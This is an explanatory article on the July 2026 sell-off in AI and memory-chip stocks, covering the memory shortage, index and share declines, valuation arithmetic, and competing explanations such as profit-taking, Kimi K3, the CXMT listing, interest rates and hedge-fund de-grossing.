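# The July 2026 sell-off in AI stocks and the argument over whether a bubble had burst

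## What were AI stocks, and why had they risen so much by June 2026?

The July 2026 sell-off in AI stocks was a sharp fall in shares of companies that earn their money from the building of artificial intelligence, especially chipmakers. It immediately followed the best quarter on record for US chip shares. Losses were mild in the broad US stock market, severe among chipmakers and worst in Seoul, where two memory-chip companies dominate the main share index. Many investors already suspected that AI shares were in a bubble, and the fall started an argument about whether it had burst.

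"AI stocks" is a loose term for shares whose price depends heavily on spending on AI. It covers chipmakers, the large cloud companies and the few publicly traded AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known developers, were still private in June 2026. Many technology companies fall outside the term, including software firms, which had a bad year because investors feared that AI agents would do the work of the people who use their products. *AI bubble fears spread as SpaceX preps a record IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that by some tallies the S&P software index had lost as much as $2 trillion since late 2025, even though bets on AI had lifted global markets for two years.

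### Who pays whom

The chain of payments starts with users, such as businesses that pay an AI developer for a chatbot or coding agent. They used to pay mainly by subscription, but by mid-2026 US developers had begun charging by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word (Rapley, 2026, *Did SpaceX puncture the AI bubble?*). Heavy users therefore pay more. Developers spend much of their money renting computing power from the hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud and data-center companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle).

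Hyperscalers in turn buy the equipment that goes inside the data centers, most importantly AI processors, a market that Nvidia leads, and memory chips, which store data for the processors. Three companies make most of the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their main memory products are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM built in stacked layers to raise performance and cut power use (S&P Global, 2026). Vivek Arya, a chip analyst at Bank of America, estimated that memory makes up roughly 35% of capital spending on AI infrastructure, according to *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

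This chain is fragile because hyperscalers pay for chips now and find out over the following years what users will pay for the computing. A chipmaker's quarterly sales therefore depend on what a few very large customers expect, and its share price depends on what investors think those customers will do next. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, said in Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks’ Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026) that the biggest concern was whether hyperscalers would keep raising their investment after 2026, though he expected them to.

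### Why a memory shortage became profit

Memory makers cannot raise output quickly when demand jumps, because a new plant needs clean rooms that take years to build. Lichtenberg reports that Micron did not expect the first silicon from its new Idaho plant until mid-2027. Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary* gives expected 2026 growth in DRAM shipments as a percentage in the low to mid 20s.

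Demand had grown far more than that. Micron could meet only 50% to 75% of its customers' demand, according to *费城半导体指数飙升81%，“三巨头”市值暴增2万亿领涨美股芯片股* (后, 2026), even though it had closed its 29-year-old consumer business to free capacity for data centers. Micron had already warned in March that a memory shortage was holding back demand for servers of every kind (*Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2026). Prices rose sharply because demand far exceeded a nearly fixed supply. The research firm Gartner expected DRAM prices to rise 125% over 2026 and NAND prices 234%, according to the Miami Herald's *Micron sits at the center of a red-hot chip rally*.

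To see how this affects profits, suppose a company makes 100 chips a year, the most it can make, at a total cost of $600.

| Invented example | Normal year | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $10 | $20 | $5 |
| Sales | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Costs | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Profit or loss | $400 profit | $1,400 profit | $100 loss |

In the shortage the company's sales double, but its costs stay put, so the whole extra $1,000 is profit. Profit rises by 250%.

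Micron's accounts closely resemble the table. Micron (2026) reported sales of $41.5 billion for the quarter that ended on May 28, 2026, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. The cost of the goods it sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. Operating profit, which is profit before interest and tax, rose from $2.2 billion to $33.3 billion. About 97 cents of every extra dollar of sales became operating profit.

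Very little of the growth came from selling more chips. Micron's average DRAM price rose by a little over 60% in a single quarter, according to *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026), and DRAM sales rose by 67% in the same quarter, according to Lichtenberg, so volume grew by only a few percent.

SK Hynix also grew sharply, though slightly more slowly. Its sales for April to June rose 257% from a year earlier and its operating profit 557%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's memory chipmaker SK hynix posts record earnings in Q2* (2026). Operating profit came to 76% of sales, up from the 41% a year earlier reported in Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record Q2 as AI drives HBM growth*. One likely reason for the slower growth is that SK Hynix concentrates on high-bandwidth memory, the most advanced AI memory, which gained less from the shortage than ordinary DRAM did. Makers agree its prices and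 volumes with customers in advance, whereas a jump in ordinary DRAM prices reaches profits quickly, as 박 (2026) points out in *SK하이닉스, 2분기 영업이익 60.5조원 사상 최대…컨센은 하회*.

This also works in reverse. In the glut column of the table, the company still makes and sells 100 chips but loses money. Memory makers have been through this cycle many times. Prices spike, they build too many plants, the extra supply makes prices collapse, and they stop building. High prices also drive customers away. Arya called expensive memory a "tax" on data centers and warned that it could destroy demand for phones and cars. Apple had already raised its prices to cover the cost of memory.

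### The rally at its peak

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. A share index tracks the combined price of a group of shares, and most well-known indexes give more weight to companies with higher market values. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies, the Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the shares on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index covers 30 US-listed chip stocks. The Kospi is South Korea's main index.

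These indexes did not all peak on the same day. The S&P 500 set its record close on June 2. On July 9 it closed less than 1% lower, at 7,543.66, according to The Star's *Nasdaq surges as chip rally offsets Iran fears* (2026), so the record was between that figure and about 7,620. The Nasdaq Composite climbed above 27,000 at the beginning of June. *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom* (Jun, 2026) reported that the Kospi closed at a record 9,114.55 on June 22. The Philadelphia index also set its record in June, and by July 13 it had fallen more than 11%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026).

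Nvidia, worth about $5 trillion, was the most valuable company in the world. It still was on July 17, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026). RTHK's *Nasdaq hits record high as Micron joins US$1tn club* (2026) reports that Micron's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time on May 26. On June 22 SK Hynix overtook Samsung as South Korea's most valuable company, with a market value of 2,080.4 trillion won, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung to become South Korea’s most valuable company* (2026).

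The gains were extremely uneven. In the second quarter the Philadelphia index rose 87.8%, its largest quarterly gain in records going back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). For the half-year to June 30, 金融界's *道指再创新高，芯片股卷土重来，闪迪半年飙涨857%、费城半导体指数翻倍* (2026) lists gains for the main US indexes and for Sandisk, a US maker of NAND. The table compares them with those of the other big names.

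| Index or share | Gain | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 9.6% | 2026 to June 30 | 金融界 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 12.8% | 2026 to June 30 | 金融界 |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 101% | 2026 to June 30 | 金融界 |
| Nvidia | 4.5% | 2026 to June 29 | Advisor Perspectives |
| SK Hynix | more than 340% | 2026 to June 22 | The Business Times |
| Micron | 301% | 2026 to June 29 | Advisor Perspectives |
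| Micron | 836.5% | 12 months to June 30 | Axios |
| Sandisk | 858% | 2026 to June 30 | 金融界 |

Nvidia, the company most people associate with the AI boom, was the weakest stock in the chip index for the year. Sean Sun, a portfolio manager at Thornburg Investment Management, said investors were following the supply bottlenecks, which by 2026 were in memory chips. So the rally of early 2026 was largely a bet on a memory shortage.

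A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Both are measured from the peak, regardless of how much the price had risen before it. A share that has doubled from $100 to $200 and then drops to $160 is in a bear market, but anyone who bought it at $100 is still 60% ahead.

### Were they expensive?

Investors often judge a share by its forward price-earnings ratio, which is the price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. A ratio of 20 means that buyers pay $20 for each dollar of that profit. According to Advisor Perspectives, the Philadelphia index had a ratio of about 26 at the end of June, compared with a ten-year average of 19. The S&P 500's ratio was 20. Ratios varied widely among individual chipmakers. Arm, which designs processors, traded at more than 140 times expected profit and Intel at about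 100. Nvidia was at 18, its lowest since 2018, and Micron at about eight.

By this ratio, a share that had risen more than ninefold over 12 months was among the cheapest in the industry. But the ratio uses next year's expected profit, which may be unusually high.

Suppose investors value the whole of the invented chip company at $11,200. During the shortage it earns $1,400 a year, so its price is eight times its profit, which looks like a bargain. If the price of a chip then returns to $10, profit returns to $400, and the same $11,200 is 28 times profit. Whether the shares are cheap depends on how long the shortage lasts. If 15 times profit is a fair price in normal times, the company is worth $6,000 without a shortage, and each year of shortage adds $1,000 of profit. Ignoring tax and interest, the shortage would have to last a little over five years to justify $11,200.

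This is why memory shares have usually had single-digit ratios in their best years, and why some on Wall Street read Micron's ratio of 8 as a sign that its profits had peaked. Optimists pointed to the 16 five-year contracts Micron had signed, which oblige customers to pay for agreed volumes whether or not they take them. Prices under the contracts can't fall below a floor that Micron said would still give it a better gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) than the best quarter of any earlier cycle. Bank of America argued that Micron therefore deserved a ratio of 12 to 15 instead of its historical 8 to 10.

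The contracts make a collapse into losses less likely, but they protect much less of the boom than the optimists suggest. Ansari and Garg report that Micron's management described $100 billion as the minimum revenue it could enforce under the agreements. The company forecast sales of about $50 billion for the next quarter alone, so the guaranteed minimum for a five-year period was worth about two quarters of sales at the June pace.

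A bubble here means a rise in prices beyond what plausible future profits justify, sustained by buyers who expect to sell at a higher price. A huge price gain alone does not prove there is a bubble. Micron's quarterly profit per share rose 1,215% in a year, from $1.91 to $25.11, which was even faster than its share price rose. Anyone who called the shares a bubble in June 2026 had to argue that the profits would not last, and the history of the memory-chip business gave them decent grounds.

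According to Axios, researchers have found that market booms that later collapse tend to show accelerating gains, rising volatility and a surge in new share issues. Chip stocks had plenty of the first two, and SK Hynix was preparing to raise tens of billions of dollars in a US listing. By June 29, the Philadelphia index had closed up or down by less than 1% on only one day that month. On its best day in June it gained 7.9%, and on its worst it lost more than 10%.

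## What fell in the United States, when, and by how much?

The selling started in June, before the record quarter had ended, and came in bursts separated by sharp rebounds. Chip shares had one very bad week before the Philadelphia index set its record on June 22. The Nasdaq reached its low on July 29.

News reports from these weeks mix closing prices with intraday prices, which are taken during trading. On the afternoon of July 17, for example, ABC News reported Nvidia down 1.4%, but it closed down 2.21%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). The figures below are closing prices unless marked as intraday.

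### June: two falls, two recoveries

In early June chip stocks had their worst week since 2020 (Amir, *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020*, 2026). The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down about 5% during trading on June 4 and again on June 5, going by the Beijing-dated headlines listed in 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至跌4% 美光科技下跌5%* (2026). The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq had peaked just before this and did not regain their highs that month, but the chip index was at a new record by June 22.

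The next day chip shares dropped again, after a fall of nearly 10% in South Korea. ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026) reported intraday losses by the afternoon of more than 10% for Micron and Sandisk, 3% for Nvidia and 1.4% for the Nasdaq. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at the trading firm Interactive Brokers, called it "a downdraft, not a crash", and he looked right for a week. Buying the dips had worked all year, and anyone who bought Sandisk that afternoon was about 15% ahead a week later, as its gain for the year rose from 735% to 858% by June 30.

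### July 1 to 17: into a bear market

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 6.3% on July 1, the first day of the new quarter, and 5.4% on July 2, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026). The two falls compound to 11.4%, which headlines rounded up to 12%. Micron lost more than 10% on July 1. Sandisk fell by about as much, as did the chip-equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research.

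On July 2, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, closed at a record 52,900 while chip stocks were still falling. Apple's shares had jumped 5% on a report that it was telling suppliers to prepare for 10 million foldable iPhones. The Dow, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq all finished that week higher.

July 7 followed the same pattern more mildly. The Philadelphia index lost 4.65% and the Dow 0.25%, according to *美股收盘* (2026), a market report from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Intel fell more than 9%, while several large oil companies gained more than 3%. Chip shares rallied on July 9, but the rally was short. The S&P 500 rose 0.4% on July 15 after strong profit reports, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 7/15/2026* (2026). Sandisk still lost nearly 30% over that week.

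On Friday, July 17, the Philadelphia semiconductor index entered a bear market, down 21% from its June 22 record, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures in 第一财经's *费城半导体指数跌入熊市，日本股王一个月腰斩* (2026). It fell 1.6% that day, which took its loss for July to 18.2%, according to 鉅亨網's *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25%* (2026). Nineteen large US technology stocks had each lost more than a quarter of their value so far in July, and Sandisk and Micron had fallen the most.

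Bear markets are common in chip stocks. In the previous ten years the Philadelphia index had fallen six times by more than 20%, or about once every 20 months, and 31 times by more than 10%. The S&P 500 had fallen twice by more than 20% and eight times by more than 10%. Chip stocks usually fall this far without a bubble bursting, so the index's entry into a bear market on July 17 is weak evidence on its own that one had burst.

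That Friday was also the first bad day of the month for most of the rest of the market. All 11 S&P 500 sectors except energy fell. The S&P 500 lost 1.01% and the Nasdaq 1.4%. Xinhua reported that it was the first week since early June in which all three main indexes declined.

### July 27 to 29: the worst days

Memory stocks fell the most in the last week of July. Sandisk dropped 11% on Monday, July 27, and 14.2% on Tuesday, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Major global selloff in chip stocks* (2026), which had already concluded that the AI bubble was starting to deflate. Micron fell 8.9% on Tuesday. The Nasdaq was down as much as 1.8% intraday.

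The S&P 500 rose 0.2% that Tuesday, even though one of the year's most popular AI stocks lost a seventh of its value. The Dow gained more than 500 points while the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell for a third day, according to 证券时报's *盘中急拉，道指涨超500点！费城半导体指数三连跌*. The Dow closed at about 52,747, 0.3% below its July 2 record.

On Wednesday the selling spread to the broader market. The Dow fell 1,153 points, or 2.19%, its largest one-day percentage loss since April 2025, according to 樊's *美债掀黑色星期三！道指重挫超1100点，半导体仍处风暴眼* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 1.52% and the Nasdaq 1.74%. Chip shares again did far worse. Micron fell more than 10%, Applied Materials 8.4%, Sandisk 7.32% and Nvidia 3.55%, and a chip-stock exchange-traded fund dropped 5.5%, its fifth loss in a row. The Philadelphia index closed more than 5% lower, according to TVBS's *晶片股拋售潮未止 美股收黑費半跌逾5%* (2026).

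Unusually, the Dow lost more than the Nasdaq on July 29. Oil prices and long-term interest rates had both jumped that day, which hurts most companies, including those unconnected to AI. The day's losses were therefore partly a general decline in stocks, which came during a month when chip stocks were already doing badly.

### How far each one fell

The table compares prices near the top with prices at or near the bottom. The figures for the three individual shares start at the end of June, and those for Micron and Nvidia end on July 17.

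| Index or share | Near the top | Near the bottom | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | about 14,700 (June 22, estimate) | just under 10,500 (July 29) | about -29% |
| Nasdaq Composite | above 27,000 (early June) | 24,442.94 (July 29) | about -10% |
| S&P 500 | 7,544 to 7,620 (June 2) | 7,316.15 (July 29) | -3% to -4% |
| Dow | 52,900 (July 2) | 51,594.14 (July 29) | -2.5% |
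| Sandisk | 9.6 times its January price (June 30) | under 4.5 times (July 29) | more than -53% |
| Micron | June 30 close | July 17 close | more than -25% |
| Nvidia | up 4.5% for the year (June 29) | up 10% for the year (July 17, intraday) | about +5% |

The figure for the Philadelphia index's fall is a calculation. The index ended 2025 at about 7,080, gained 101% in the first half of 2026, and then lost 18.2% by July 17, which put it at about 11,640. That was 21% below the record, so the record must have been near 14,700. During trading on July 29 the index was at 10,483.39, down 5%, according to 东方财富网's *费城半导体指数跌5% 美光科技跌超7%* (2026), and it closed slightly lower. The true fall could be a percentage point larger or smaller.

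Micron's loss by July 29 was almost certainly bigger than the table shows, because the shares fell about 18% in the last two days.

The Nasdaq only just reached a correction. At its lowest point on July 29, it was 10% below its June peak, according to *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026). It closed that day 9.5% below 27,000, and the peak was somewhat above 27,000.

Nvidia gained about 5% between the end of June and the day the chip index entered a bear market. That largely explains why the Nasdaq held up, since Nvidia has a much larger weight in that index than Micron or Sandisk. The shares that collapsed were mostly the ones that had risen most on the memory shortage.

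### Where the money went

Investors call it a rotation when they sell one group of shares and buy another but keep their money in stocks. Constantin describes the early July trade as a move from companies that build AI infrastructure to companies that sell AI to businesses, chiefly makers of enterprise software. The second group's shares had been among the year's losers, so they were comparatively cheap.

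Shares outside software also rose. Strong bank profits took the S&P 500's financial sector to record closes on both July 15 and July 16, according to 第一财经, and an index of transport companies was up more than 30% for the year. Apple hit a new high on July 27 as memory shares tumbled, according to another headline in 每日经济新闻. David Royal, chief financial and investment officer at the fund manager Thrivent, called the spread of gains to more sectors a very healthy sign.

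The evidence for a rotation is mostly that prices moved in opposite directions. Every share sold has a buyer, so money doesn't move out of chip stocks and into software stocks. Investors change how much they will pay for each. But July 2 and July 28 are hard to explain without a rotation, because the Dow rose strongly as chip stocks sank. If investors had been leaving the stock market altogether, the Dow would have fallen too. It did fall on July 17 and July 29, so "rotation" doesn't describe those days.

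### Down by half, and still up fourfold

The World Socialist Web Site reported that Sandisk lost more than half its market value between the start of July and July 28, but that its shares still cost about four times what they had at the start of the year.

Sandisk's shares rose 858% from the start of January to June 30, so $100 of stock grew to $958. The shares then lost a little more than half their value in four weeks, a drop of about five times their January price. The original $100 of stock was still worth well over $400, a profit of more than 300%.

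An investor who bought on June 30 had lost more than half their money. How much damage the fall did depends a good deal on how many investors bought that late, which can't be determined from the price alone. Share prices that rise this fast tend to attract many late buyers.

Percentages also make recoveries look bigger than they are. After the further fall on July 29, Sandisk was worth at most $444 on this scale. Getting back to $958 would take a gain of about 116%.

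### July 30 and 31

The rebound began the next day, July 30, when the Philadelphia chip index rose more than 8%, Micron 18% and Sandisk 26%, according to 金融界's *隔夜美股* (2026). On the scale above, Sandisk rose to about $560 at most, still more than 40% below its June 30 price. The chip index had recovered only about a fifth of the points lost since June 22, so it remained in a bear market.

Microsoft, which had reported its results the evening before, gained the most in dollar terms. Its shares, which had been down 19% for the year, rose 15.5%. That added about $450 billion to its market value, the largest one-day increase on record for any company. Nvidia rose a little over 2%. The S&P 500 gained 1.66%, the Dow 1.19% and the Nasdaq 2.78%, to 25,122.18. Chip and software stocks, which had moved in opposite directions at the start of the month, both rose.

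On July 31, the Philadelphia index opened strongly but gave up a 5% gain and turned negative within the first hour of trading, according to *深夜！美股直线跳水，费城半导体指数回吐5%涨幅转跌* (杜, 2026). Sandisk went from almost 10% up to more than 6% down. Apple, which had been a refuge all month, was down more than 9%, its steepest fall since April 2025, while Amazon was up more than 14%. These are all intraday figures. Wall Street closed higher, with Amazon calming nerves about AI, Subhani's newspaper reported.

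The Nasdaq ended July down 3.2%, about half its loss for the month two days earlier. Subhani notes that this was the index's worst July in 20 years, though a loss of that size would be unremarkable in most other months.

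## Why did investors sell?

By July 13, chip shares had already fallen about 12% from their record, before most of the news that people later blamed for the sell-off. BNN Bloomberg reported that day that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was still up 83% for the year, which puts it near 13,000, against a record of roughly 14,700. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, published its results on July 16. The Chinese AI model Kimi K3 came out on July 17, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT started trading in Shanghai on July 27.

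The table divides the index's fall into three stages. All the levels are estimates.

| Stage | Index at the end | Points lost | Share of the whole fall | Chip and AI news blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 to July 10 | about 13,000 | 1,700 | 40% | none of the three items above |
| July 13 to 17 | about 11,640 | 1,360 | 32% | TSMC (July 16), Kimi K3 (July 17) |
| July 20 to 29 | about 10,450 | 1,190 | 28% | CXMT (July 27) |

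### The trouble with same-day explanations

ABC News linked the losses of July 17 to TSMC's results. The Wall Street Journal linked them to Kimi K3, according to a summary in InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026). Both may be partly right, but each explanation would have sounded just as convincing if the other had been the whole cause. Reporters have to explain a fall within hours, several things that could lower prices happen on most days, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without one of them.

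Daily reports also favor public causes, because reporters have to choose among the events they can see. Funds don't announce that their lenders are forcing them to sell. News that this had happened to one large hedge fund came out only on July 30, after the worst of the selling.

Timing and the pattern of losses are more reliable checks on why investors sold. A cause must have come before the selling, and the shares most exposed to it should have fallen more than the rest.

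### Profit-taking

Analysts told ABC News that the chip sell-off was mainly due to profit-taking, which means selling to lock in gains after a long rise. When many investors do this at once, they have to accept lower prices to find buyers. The analysts gave worries about AI spending as a second reason.

Profit-taking fits the pattern across shares well, since the biggest winners of the first half fell most in July. It doesn't explain why investors sold in July rather than in May, because holders of chip shares had already held large gains for months. The first big fall came on the first day of a new quarter, when some fund managers adjust their holdings, but it is only a guess that this caused the selling.

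Funds that track US chip stocks took in about $12 billion over two weeks in June, then lost about $11 billion in the week to June 24. BNN Bloomberg, citing LSEG Lipper data, called that the largest weekly outflow this century. Nearly all the new money left within three weeks of arriving, which suggests that much of it came from traders chasing the rally. Long-term holders cashing in years of gains would have produced an outflow without the earlier inflow.

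But the outflow alone didn't cause the market to fall. The week to June 24 included both the index's record close and the sharp drop the next day, so some investors probably withdrew because prices had fallen. By June 30, the index was also back within about 3% of its record.

### TSMC's results

On July 16 TSMC, whose customers include Nvidia, reported higher profit and revenue than analysts had forecast, and said it would spend more on new capacity than it had planned. By Friday afternoon its shares were down more than 3%.

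TSMC builds mostly because customers want more chips than it can make, so its plans to spend more were good news about demand for Nvidia's processors and even better news for the companies that sell TSMC its machines. Higher spending can still reasonably lower a chipmaker's own share price, because the money leaves the company now and the new factories will be underused if demand disappoints.

Those companies fell anyway. Applied Materials, which makes chip-production equipment, was down 4.6% on Friday afternoon, more than TSMC. AMD lost a little over 1% and Intel 0.8%, and Nvidia fell too. If investors had been responding to the plan's effect on each company, Applied Materials should have gained. They may instead have already distrusted AI spending by any company, and TSMC's announcement prompted them to sell.

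TSMC's results could have affected at most two days of trading that week, and they can't explain the 12% fall before the week began.

### Kimi K3 and the fear of cheap AI

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3 on July 17. *Kimi K3 sparks new 'DeepSeek moment,' reshaping AI's winners and losers* (Yang, 2026) reports that the model matched leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on several important tasks at a fraction of the cost. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot promised to release it openly by the end of the month.

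Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than expected. Chinese developers generally design their models to use less computing power, partly because US export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. If companies can do most of their work with such models, the hyperscalers may have ordered too many processors. This shift might happen gradually. InternetUA gives the example of the delivery company DoorDash, which cut its costs by using Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for lighter ones.

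The Philadelphia index fell 1.6% on the day Kimi K3 launched, or about 190 points, which was less than 5% of its total fall from June 22 to July 29. Stories about Kimi K3 often quoted the index's loss of about 10% for the week, but it had already fallen about 8.5% by Thursday's close.

The mix of shares doesn't fit well with a fall in demand for AI hardware either. Memory makes up about a third of AI infrastructure spending, so such a fall should hurt Micron along with Nvidia, but on Friday afternoon Micron was up 3.5% and Sandisk nearly 2%. InternetUA lists Micron among the shares under pressure at the end of the day, so any loss must have come very late.

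The model seems to have had a bigger effect on estimates of what its direct competitors were worth. Tony Sycamore, a market analyst at the trading firm IG, said the launch had reduced valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was listed on a stock exchange, by $314 billion (*Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade*, 2026). Shares in Chinese chipmakers rose the following Monday, with Semiconductor Manufacturing International gaining as much as 5.4% in Shanghai, because investors expected competition among AI developers to increase spending on chips. US chip shares were supposedly falling because investors feared that this spending would decrease.

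Optimists argued that Kimi K3 would help chipmakers and AI infrastructure, a view reported in TechNews' *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街 Baker：反益晶片／AI 基建* (2026). Lango (2026) made the same argument in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, pointing out that the model had run into a shortage of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, within days of its launch.

Whether cheap AI helps or hurts chipmakers depends on how much more people use it. If a new model halves the computing needed for each task and people then run three times as many tasks, total demand for computing rises by 50%. If they run only 50% more tasks, demand falls by 25%. A shortage at one Chinese startup, which couldn't freely buy the best chips anyway, is weak evidence of which will happen worldwide. January 2025 offers better evidence. A cheap model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, set off a similar fall in US technology shares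 that month. The shares recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced many billions of dollars of new investment.

### CXMT and the supply of memory

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM in Hefei, China. Its shares rose 466% on their first day of trading in Shanghai, July 27, according to Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026). By the close, CXMT was worth more than 3.2 trillion yuan (about $470 billion), making it the most valuable company listed on China's mainland exchanges.

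CXMT said it would use the proceeds, expected to exceed 66 billion yuan (nearly $10 billion), to expand capacity, improve its technology and fund research. More capacity threatens other memory makers because their record profits came almost entirely from high prices. The invented company from the June example made a profit of $1,400 by selling 100 chips at $20 each. If new supply pushes the price down 10%, to $18, and costs stay the same, its profit falls by $200, or 14%.

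CXMT was still fairly small, with 7.67% of the world DRAM market at the end of 2025. If it doubled its output, world supply would rise by about 8%, roughly a third of the growth the industry already expected in 2026 alone. New plants also take years to build, so the listing could have little effect on memory prices in the near future. It mattered because it suggested that the shortage might end sooner. Micron's share price made sense only if high profits lasted several years, and a well-funded competitor made that less likely.

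Much of this may not have been news on July 27, because CXMT had published its plans in its prospectus and the offer had fixed how much cash it would raise before trading began. The 466% jump gave CXMT no extra money for factories, but it showed that investors in Shanghai would pay a very high price for a memory company, which would make it cheap for CXMT to raise more later.

The timing fits reasonably well, since Shanghai closes before New York opens and the Philadelphia index fell 2.23% that Monday. Insider Monkey's *CXMT’s Blockbuster IPO Hits MU, SNDK and WDC* reports that Micron, Sandisk and the storage maker Western Digital all came under pressure. On Tuesday the selling hit Seoul, where analysts named CXMT as one of the reasons, along with stretched valuations and tension in the Middle East (Lee, 2026, *'Black Tuesday'*).

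The losses on July 28 weaken the case that investors sold because of CXMT. CXMT makes DRAM, as Micron does, while Sandisk makes NAND, so Sandisk should have been safer than Micron. Yet Sandisk fell much further. Investors may have been thinking of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese NAND maker, but it had filed for its own listing back in May.

Subhani said investors had overreacted a bit to CXMT. The company did not yet make high-bandwidth memory on a commercial scale, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still dominated the market for the memory most in demand for AI data centers. Subhani also expected the memory shortage to last until at least 2030.

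The Chinese chipmaker CXMT makes ordinary DRAM, which had gained more from the shortage than high-bandwidth memory. The part of the market open to Chinese competition was therefore also the part with the most inflated profits. But if investors had been selling memory makers according to their exposure to CXMT, SK Hynix, which concentrates on high-bandwidth memory, should have fallen less than Samsung. On July 28 it fell 14.65%, while Samsung fell 13.39%. Problems with trading in Seoul that day make the comparison imperfect, but it doesn't support that explanation.

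### Interest rates and Iran

Higher interest rates lower share prices in two ways. They make borrowing more expensive, which matters a lot to companies building data centers with debt. They also reduce what a distant profit is worth today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 now at an interest rate of 5%, but about $56 at 6%.

In July, investors had good reason to think about higher interest rates. On July 17, futures prices implied a 52% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in September, ABC News reported. The trading firm Citadel Securities expected an increase sooner, in the last week of July, according to 每日经济新闻's *神话落幕！华尔街“AI股神”婚礼前爆仓出局* (2026).

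The war with Iran also made an interest rate increase more likely. The United States carried out new strikes on Iranian targets on July 12 and another wave by July 17. Fighting that threatens oil supplies raises the price of oil, which adds to inflation and to the pressure to raise rates. Oil and interest rates are therefore better treated as a single cause of the sell-off.

Rising oil prices and interest rates could explain the two days when nearly everything fell. On July 17 only the energy sector rose, and on July 29 oil prices and long-term interest rates jumped. But rates and oil affect all companies, and for most of July the losses were concentrated in chip stocks, with the Dow setting a record on July 2.

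Rising interest rates also don't explain why memory shares collapsed. Higher rates should most hurt shares whose buyers are paying for profits many years away, such as Arm, which traded at 140 times expected earnings. Micron, a memory-chip maker, traded at about eight times expected earnings.

### Crowded positions

Some selling depends on who owns the shares, how much they have borrowed, and how many other investors own the same shares, and has little to do with news.

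Investors call a trade crowded when a large share of them have already made it. Few buyers are then left to push the price higher, and when it falls, many investors lose money and want to sell at the same time. In Bank of America's July survey of investors, 82% named owning chip stocks as the most crowded trade in the world, according to 张 in *拯救AI交易？*. Momentum funds add to the selling. They buy shares that have recently risen and sell those that have recently fallen, so a sharp drop turns them from buyers of a stock into sellers.

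The best data on this come from prime brokers, the departments of large banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades. Each prime broker sees only its own clients' daily trades.

Goldman Sachs's figures show that hedge funds started selling technology stocks before the peak. *Hedge funds dumped chip stocks for a fourth week* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that technology was the US sector they sold most in the week to July 3, for the fourth week in a row. The selling therefore began about June 8, two weeks before the chip index's record. The funds were buying energy, real estate and consumer staples at the same time. The figures don't separate funds closing bets on rising prices from funds opening bets on falling ones.

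*Hedge funds sold chip stocks for a fourth week* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that hedge funds' AI positions were still near record highs in early July, even after four weeks of selling. The funds therefore had a lot left to sell when prices fell further.

Hedge funds that focus on Asian shares had cut their positions for eight trading days in a row by July 27, and their cuts over five days were the largest on record, according to a Goldman report described in 金融界's *高盛：因AI概念股暴跌 亚洲股票对冲基金遭遇史上最大月度回撤* (2026). The funds had lost an average of 18.6% in July, and those with the most money in AI had lost the most. This run of cuts began around July 16, before Kimi K3 and well before CXMT.

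Goldman later described July as one of the sharpest episodes in the past decade of hedge funds "de-grossing", or cutting both their long and short positions, according to International Business Times' *Goldman Sachs Says Hedge Funds Had Their Worst Underperformed Against The S&P* (2026). The shares most popular with hedge funds trailed the S&P 500 by more than in any other month in over 20 years of records.

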